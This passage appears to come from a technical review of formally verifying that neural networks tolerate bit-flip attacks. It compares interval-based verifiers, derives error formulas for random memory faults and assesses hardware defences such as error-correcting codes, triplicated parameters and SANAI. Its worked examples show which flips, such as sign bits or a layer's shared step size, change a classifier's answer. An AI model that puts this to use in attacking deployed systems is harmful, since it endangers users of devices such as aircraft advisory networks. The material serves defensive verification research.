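When two layers change, the unknowns multiply each other. Suppose a neuron in the first changed layer outputs 1 + α and the next weight is 1 + β, where α and β both lie between −0.5 and 0.5. Their product is

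$$(1+\alpha)(1+\beta) = 1 + \alpha + \beta + \alpha\beta$$

The product's true range is 0.25 to 2.25. A star set can't contain the term αβ, so ModelStar replaces it with a new unknown between −0.25 and 0.25 that it treats as independent of α and β. This lowers the bottom of the computed range to −0.25, so the product appears able to change sign even though it is always positive. Products of unknowns also cause the extra difficulty in Wurm's complexity result.

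Letting the input vary causes the same problem, because an unknown input then multiplies an unknown weight. ModelStar's experiments therefore use single inputs. The ACAS Xu aircraft properties each cover a range of inputs, and Zubair and colleagues tested one network at the midpoint of each range, whereas BFAVerifier's proofs cover the entire range.

### The experiments behind the 60% claim

Zubair and colleagues measure ε as a percentage of a layer's weight range (its largest weight minus its smallest). Their main comparison uses 200 handwritten digits and a network with five hidden layers, which classifies all 200 correctly before its parameters change.

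When every weight in the first layer could change by 0.03% of the range, ModelStar proved 189 images safe and the method of Weng and colleagues proved 52, a difference of 137 images, or 68.5 percentage points. ModelStar's abstract claims up to 60% more verified samples but doesn't tie the figure to a particular experiment. The figure makes most sense in percentage points, because 189 is more than three times 52.

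The advantage was sometimes larger when two layers changed. For some changes to the third and fourth layers, ModelStar proved all 200 images safe, while the older method proved none. For changes to the output layer, which has no ReLU after it, all the methods gave similar results.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Zubair and colleagues wrote their own version of Weng and colleagues' method from the published algorithm because the original code was unavailable. They also left Tsai and colleagues' method out of the two-layer test, saying that it gives no way to bound the outputs when several layers change. But Tsai and colleagues do bound the margin for that case, and the margin is enough to decide whether the class can change.

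ModelStar can handle very large layers, such as the first fully connected layer of the image classifier VGG19, which has about 103 million weights. With changes of up to 0.01% of the range, ModelStar proved 15 of 20 images safe, compared with 8 for the older method. Larger changes took longer to analyze, with an average of two hours per image at 1%.

On a convolutional digit classifier, ModelStar proved all 20 test images safe for changes of up to 0.5% in the first layer and 0.2% in the second. For the next three layers, the limits were about 0.05%, 0.04% and 0.03%. Zubair and colleagues attribute this drop mainly to combining unknowns in those layers, so it doesn't show that the layers are more fragile.

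### Why a small interval does not cover a sign-bit flip

Flipping bit j of a parameter moves it by $2^{j-1}$ steps. In the quantisation scheme used by Zhang and colleagues, every 8-bit weight in a layer is within 127 steps of zero, so the weight range is at most 254 steps and one step is at least 1/254, or 0.39%, of the range. The table gives the half-width needed to cover flips in every weight of a layer at once.

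| Bits that may flip in each 8-bit weight | Largest move, in steps | Half-width needed, as a share of the weight range |
|---|---|---|
| lowest bit | 1 | at least 0.39% |
| any of the lowest two | 3 | at least 1.2% |
| any of the lowest four | 15 | at least 5.9% |
| any of the lowest six | 63 | at least 25% |
| sign bit only | 128 | at least 50.4% |

If the weights were 8-bit integers, the 0.03% interval behind ModelStar's headline comparison would be less than a tenth of one step, too small to cover even a flip of the lowest bit. With 16-bit integers, it could cover any flips in the lowest four bits of all 802,816 weights. Small intervals suit high-precision storage and analogue errors better than integers with few bits.

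The convolutional network's first layer did better. Its 0.5% interval is slightly wider than one 8-bit step if the largest positive and negative weights are about the same size. The interval would then cover flipping the lowest bit of all 72 filter weights at once, while a proof for m = 1 covers only one of those flips at a time.

Intervals on the weights of a whole layer are not useful if they must cover a sign-bit flip in every weight. They would need a half-width of 128 steps, which would allow all the weights to become 0. The layer's output would then no longer depend on its input, so the network would give every image the same answer. The certificate could therefore hold for images of at most one class.

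The hidden layer of the four-bit network shows why neither type of guarantee implies the other. On the input (1, 1), all four weights can safely change at once, each by less than 0.5 (five steps). This covers flipping the bit worth 4 in every weight, but not flipping a sign bit, which moves a weight by 0.8 (eight steps).

One-parameter tolerance covers that flip, because no single flip in these weights changes the answer. But an attacker can flip the sign bits of both weights leading into the first hidden neuron, which changes them from −0.7 to 0.1 and from −0.3 to 0.5. The neuron then outputs 0.6 instead of 0, and the network's outputs become −0.6 and 0.371, so the answer is class 2.

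ModelStar could in principle combine the two guarantees, because it allows a different interval for each weight. One weight could have an interval wide enough for a sign-bit flip while all the others had narrow ones. A proof would have to repeat this analysis for every weight the attacker might choose. Zubair and colleagues didn't test this combination, and they gave every weight in a layer the same interval in their comparisons.

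### From intervals to probabilities

Weight intervals can also support probabilistic guarantees. A Bayesian neural network draws its weights from a probability distribution instead of using fixed values. Suppose a verifier proves that the network is safe for every choice of weights within certain intervals. If the distribution gives those intervals a total probability of 95%, a randomly drawn network is safe with probability at least 95%.

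Random memory faults also produce a distribution over networks, but research on them often estimates average damage. Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026), in *From Arithmetic to Logic*, derive the expected squared error in a neuron's weighted sum when every stored bit flips independently with probability p. If the inputs are $x_i$ and the weights $w_i$ are B-bit integers in two's complement, the expected squared error is

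$$p(1-p)\,\frac{4^B-1}{3}\sum_i x_i^2 \;+\; p^2\Big(\sum_i x_i(1+2w_i)\Big)^2$$

The first term is the variance. Flipping a bit with place value V moves the weight up or down by V, so each bit contributes $p(1-p)V^2$. The squared place values sum to $(4^B-1)/3$, and the sign bit accounts for about three quarters of this total.

The second term is there because the average change in a weight isn't zero. The place values of a two's complement integer add up to −1, so the average change is −p(1 + 2w). Positive weights therefore tend to fall, and weights below −1 tend to rise.

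The formula is exact under its assumptions, which include undamaged inputs. But Bacellar and colleagues warn that real faults may be correlated, for example when a whole row of memory fails. The assumption that bits flip independently also fits Rowhammer poorly, because the flips it causes can cluster.

### What the average depends on

Bacellar and colleagues conclude that lower precision makes networks more resilient, an argument that is strongest against floating-point weights because of their exponent bits. In their tests on small benchmark networks, those with 32-bit and 16-bit floating-point weights collapsed at an error rate of about $10^{-5}$ per bit, while those with one-bit weights remained usable up to about $10^{-3}$.

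The formula measures error in steps, and a 4-bit step is much larger than an 8-bit step, so the formula doesn't show that 4-bit integers are better. Relative to the square of the layer's largest weight, the variance factor is 85/49, or 1.73, with 4 bits and 21,845/16,129, or 1.35, with 8 bits, so the 4-bit weight has about 28% more variance at the same error rate per bit.

Sparsity helps because an error in a weight has no effect when its input is 0. If only k inputs are active, the variance grows in proportion to k and the squared average error in proportion to k². The experiments tested a related kind of sparsity by removing weights. Networks with at least 90% of their weights removed outlasted dense ones, even after allowing for the extra storage that sparse formats need.

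Wider networks did worse. At an error rate of $10^{-5}$, a digit classifier with 1,024 hidden neurons lost nearly 40% of its accuracy, while one with 64 remained robust. Bacellar and colleagues attribute this to the squared average error, but that term contains p² and should be small at this rate. A simpler explanation is that the wider network has 16 times as many weights, so it has about 16 times as many flips. This also reconciles the result with BFAVerifier's better results for some wider networks, because there an attack changes one parameter regardless of the network's size.

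For depth, Bacellar and colleagues use a simplified model in which every layer adds the same squared error ν and multiplies the error it receives by λ². After L layers, the total is

$$\nu\,(1 + \lambda^2 + \lambda^4 + \dots + \lambda^{2(L-1)})$$

With six layers, this is just under 2ν if λ² = 0.5, 6ν if λ² = 1, and 63ν if λ² = 2. Deeper networks lost accuracy sooner in the experiments, which fits the model. But real layers don't all have the same gain, so the formula describes a tendency and doesn't bound any particular network's error.

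### Why an average does not limit an attacker

For a neuron with one 8-bit weight, stored as 85, and an input of 1, an error rate of 0.001 per bit gives an expected squared error of about 21.9, or a root-mean-square error of about 4.7 steps. Flipping the sign bit causes an error of 128 steps, and such flips account for about three quarters of the expected squared error. Random faults flip the sign bit only once in a thousand cases, but an attacker who can reach it will flip it every time.

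The average squared error limits how often large random errors occur. By Markov's inequality, the probability of an error of at least 128 steps is at most 21.9/128², or 0.13%. This limit applies only if the faults follow the assumed distribution, which an attacker's bit flips don't.

The difference between random flips and an attack is even clearer for values that a whole layer shares. Suppose a layer has 78,400 8-bit weights, one 32-bit step size and one 8-bit offset. Only about one random flip in 15,700 hits the step size or the offset, so almost all random flips hit ordinary weights. But an attacker can alter the whole layer by flipping one bit of either shared value, as Bacellar and colleagues also point out.

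A worst-case proof can also provide a guarantee for random faults. Suppose a network with 100,000 8-bit parameters tolerates any single flip on a given input. If each bit flips independently with probability $10^{-8}$, the chance of two or more flips is about 0.003%, so the network gives the same answer with a probability of at least 99.996%. At an error rate of $10^{-5}$, the same memory has eight flips on average and the chance of at most one is only 0.3%, so the one-flip proof provides almost no guarantee.

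## What can be done about parameters that are not proved safe?

When BFAVerifier can't prove a network tolerant, its first stage still gives a list of unproved parameters. This list contains every vulnerable parameter and some harmless ones, so a defender can protect only the parameters on it. Zhang and colleagues suggest this use and give 0.01% of a network's parameters as an example of how few might need protection.

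Many of the lists of unproved parameters in the experiments were longer than 0.01% of the network's parameters. In the 5 × 50 digit network, the first stage left up to 50 parameters unproved per image on average, while 0.01% would be about 5. In the 4-bit networks with 100 neurons per layer, it left 0.1% to 0.2% unproved at r = 4. For the aircraft property with an intruder approaching from the left, it left about 2%, or about 260 of 13,305 parameters.

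### Where the unproved parameters were

In the aircraft networks, the earlier layers had a higher proportion of unproved parameters than the later ones. In the small digit networks, with 8 bits, r = 0 and n = 1, the middle layers had the highest proportion. The digit networks also had a much lower proportion of unproved biases than the aircraft networks.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the early layers of the aircraft networks extract features that all later layers depend on, so an error there spreads. For the digit networks, they suggest the middle layers have little redundancy to absorb an error. They recommend giving these layers priority.

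There may be simpler explanations. Most pixels in a digit image are black, so at r = 0 most weights in the first layer can't affect the answer. The aircraft networks have only five inputs and don't have a large share of such weights. The effect of altering a weight in an early layer also passes through more ReLUs, so loose bounds may account for some of the unproved parameters there.

Protecting the worst layers may reduce the average damage, but it doesn't produce a proof while any listed parameter in another layer stays unprotected.

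### What protecting the list would guarantee

Suppose the device corrects every flip in a listed parameter before it uses that parameter. The network then tolerates an attack on any one parameter for that input region, because the first stage has already proved that flips in unlisted parameters are harmless there. Zhang and colleagues say that the listed parameters must be protected but don't state this result as a theorem, so it is an inference from their definitions, as is the rest of this subsection.

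The guarantee holds even if an attacker damages one unlisted parameter and several listed ones, as long as the device can correct all the listed ones. It does not cover damage to two unlisted parameters, because flips that are harmless separately may do harm together.

Detecting a flip gives less protection than correcting it. A device that detects a flip can withhold its answer, so it never acts on a wrong one, but it has no answer until it reloads the parameter. For a network that advises aircraft, having no answer may be dangerous too. The check must also come after the last moment a flip could occur. A single check when the program starts doesn't catch a flip an hour later.

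The list depends on the input region. For single flips in the four-bit network, the list for the input (1, 1) contains the two weights that lead out of the second hidden neuron and the two output biases. On the input (−0.5, −0.5), the network outputs −0.5 and 0.429 and picks class 2, and the list contains the second output's bias and the first hidden neuron's bias, which was safe on (1, 1). Flipping the hidden bias's sign bit lowers that neuron's sum from 0.5 to −0.3, which ReLU turns into 0. Both outputs are then 0, and the network picks class 1 because it breaks ties in favor of that class.

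A defender who cares about both inputs has to protect the union of the two lists, which is 5 of the 12 parameters. If each of the 20 lists for the 5 × 50 network held 50 parameters, their union could hold from 50 to 1,000, depending on how much they overlap, and protecting it would cover only those 20 images. The union is more meaningful for the aircraft networks, whose regions describe whole situations.

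When r = 0, a defender can also shorten a list by testing each flip on it. In the four-bit network on (1, 1), this would reduce the list from 16 bits to the five that change the class.

### What the available protections guarantee

The table lists the properties that follow from each method's design separately from the results its developers observed in tests. Only properties that follow from the design can complete a proof of tolerance.

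| Protection | Reported cost | What the design guarantees | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| error-correcting memory | 8 check bits per 64 data bits | corrects one flip per 64-bit word, detects two | earlier attacks have defeated it |
| three copies and a vote | 0.3% slower on average, up to 8.2% more storage | corrects any damage confined to one copy | at most 0.7% of random attacks succeeded |
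| *SANAI* | no extra memory; 0.41% more chip area for a checker | corrects a fixed number of flips per group, if the check bits are intact | accuracy of 94.9% after 500 chosen flips, against 10.1% unprotected |
| range checks on 32-bit weights | 2.46% slower on average | limits how large a weight can become | some vulnerable parameters remain |
| ObfusBFA | "minimal", according to its developers | no limit on the damage from a flip | lower success rates for six attacks |

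Error-correcting codes store extra check bits, computed from the data, that let the device locate and reverse a limited number of flips. The usual memory code corrects the flip when m = n = 1, so that case needs no verifier. With n = 2, the code can only detect the flips, and with n = 4 it may miss them or make the damage worse. A defender who wants a guarantee for n flips in one listed parameter needs a code that corrects at least n flips in each group of bits it protects.

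*SANAI* uses such a code. It flips bits in each layer to find the layers where flips reduce accuracy the most, then protects the highest bits of their weights. In its stronger version, each group contains the top four bits of 12 weights. Each 48-bit group has 88 check bits, which let the device correct up to 12 flips. To avoid using more memory, *SANAI* uses a secret key to hide the check bits in the lowest bits of weights in less sensitive layers.

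Twelve weights have 12 sign bits, which proves that an attacker who flips only sign bits in the protected layers can't exceed the limit, however many weights they attack. An attack on one parameter adds at most four errors to a group, so the device can always restore that parameter's top four bits.

Both results assume that the layers holding the check bits stay undamaged. The same assumption matters for *SANAI*'s main experimental claim, that accuracy stays within about one percentage point of normal when up to 12% of bits flip. At that rate, the 48 data bits of a group in the stronger version contain 5.8 errors on average. If the group's 88 check bits flipped at the same rate, it would contain 16.3 errors on average, more than the code can correct.

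*SANAI* alone wouldn't complete a BFAVerifier proof, because it leaves the lowest four bits of each 8-bit weight unprotected, and flipping them can move the weight by up to 15 steps. The verifier would still have to prove that these smaller changes are harmless, which should be easier than covering a change of 128 steps. Hiding the check bits also alters some weights slightly, so the verifier would have to check the altered network.

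**Redundant copies** are simpler. Abumandour stores three copies of each protected parameter, and the program takes a majority vote whenever it runs the network. If an attack flips any number of bits in one copy, the other two outvote it. Storing three copies of every listed parameter would therefore satisfy the condition for one-parameter tolerance at any n.

Abumandour tested a harder case, with 32 random flips spread across all three copies, running each of six networks 1,000 times. Without the extra copies, accuracy fell by at least 10% in 52.8% to 100% of runs, depending on the network. With them, it never fell that much in three of the networks, and did so in 0.4% to 0.7% of runs in the other three. These failures require the same bit to flip in two copies. An attacker who can target both copies would succeed more often, so the results apply only to random flips.

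**Integrity checks** compare the parameters with a stored summary, such as a checksum or hash. Yan and colleagues describe one scheme, RADAR, that keeps a 2-bit checksum for each group of weights. Two bits have only four possible values, so some combinations of flips must leave the checksum unchanged. A longer hash makes this unlikely but not impossible. Comparing a parameter with an undamaged copy catches every change, and the copy can replace the damaged value.

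Other checks examine the network's outputs. DeepDyve runs a second network alongside the main one and compares their outputs, which adds 9.1% to the computation on one image task, according to Yan and colleagues. When Abumandour and colleagues attacked networks protected by DeepDyve, it detected the attack, flagging more than 96% of inputs, but couldn't restore the correct outputs, which left the networks unusable.

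### Why range checks and randomisation don't complete the proof

Abumandour's range check stores the smallest and largest parameter of a 32-bit floating-point network. If a parameter falls outside this range, the program resets its highest exponent bit to 0. In a small network that recognises spoken keywords, 52% of the parameters had a bit whose flip could reduce accuracy by 10%. The check cut this share to 7.9%. Using a separate range for each group of parameters lowered it to 6.4%, but the program then had more ranges to protect from tampering.

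A range check is almost useless for 8-bit weights. The quantiser already uses every value from −127 to 127, so a check over the full range could reject only −128. Limiting neurons' outputs doesn't help much either. Abumandour and colleagues found that it left their attack's success rate unchanged on all six image and speech classifiers, because 8-bit networks already clip those outputs to nearly the same limits.

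For floating-point networks, a range check might be more useful to a verifier than its test results suggest. If a weight lies between −2 and 2, its highest exponent bit is 0, and flips in the other bits cannot take it outside that range. A check that reliably resets the highest exponent bit would therefore keep the weight within the range. The check would also have to reject NaN explicitly, because NaN fails every comparison. The verifier could then use the interval from −2 to 2 instead of one that reaches 10³⁷. Nobody seems to have tried this, and the interval may still be too wide for a proof.

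ObfusBFA, by Yan and colleagues, inserts random dummy operations into the network and its program. These shift the positions of vulnerable bits in memory, so an attacker who has worked out which bit to flip no longer knows where it is. The attacker may know how the method works but not the random numbers it uses.

Moving the bits can make an attack much harder, but it doesn't make an intolerant network tolerant, because the harmful flip still exists. It could support a claim about probability instead. If a flip were equally likely to hit any bit, and 0.1% of the parameters were on the list, it would do harm at most 0.1% of the time. ObfusBFA's tests don't establish that moving the bits makes flips uniformly random.

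### Choosing what to protect

Defences already concentrate on small parts of a network, but they choose those parts by testing or by rules of thumb. Galil and colleagues protected between 1% and 20% of the sign bits in 16 especially vulnerable networks, starting with the largest weights, and then flipped 100,000 random sign bits. Protecting even a small share this way greatly reduced the damage, whereas protecting a random 20% of sign bits left the networks highly vulnerable. Weight size is a sensible guide for floating-point weights but not for 8-bit integers, because flipping the sign bit of an 8-bit integer changes every weight by the same amount.

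*SANAI* protects whole layers. In ResNet-18, an image classifier, the 1% of weights with the highest estimated damage from bit flips lie in layers that hold 24.8% of the model, so the method protects about 25 times as many weights as it singles out.

Abumandour protects the parameters that quantised networks keep at higher precision, such as 32-bit biases. They make up between 0.3% and 4.1% of the storage in his seven networks. His defence doesn't cover attackers who know the 8-bit weights and can search them for harmful flips. He suggests that a defender could run the same search before deployment and protect the weights it finds. A verifier's list of parameters not proved safe would be a stronger basis for choosing what to protect, because a search can miss harmful flips. But BFAVerifier's list doesn't account for flips in the upper bits of a 32-bit bias, so a defender would do best to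 protect all the high-precision parameters and the listed weights.

No study seems to have protected only the parameters that a verifier couldn't prove safe and measured the overhead. For the 5 × 50 network with 50 listed parameters, the extra memory would be roughly 400 bytes, or 0.8% of the network's size. Two extra copies of each listed parameter take 100 bytes. The program also needs the positions of these parameters, and each position among 49,960 takes 2 bytes. A flip in a stored position could make the program "repair" the wrong parameter, so the positions need three copies too, which take the other 300 bytes.

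At 8 bytes per listed parameter, keeping copies takes as much storage as error-correcting memory for the whole network once the list reaches about 1.6% of the parameters. The 20 lists for the 5 × 50 network could together exceed 1.6% if they hardly overlap. Copies would still give the stronger guarantee, because they correct any number of flips in one parameter. The list also needs to stay secret, since Zhang and colleagues point out that attackers could use BFAVerifier to find critical parameters.
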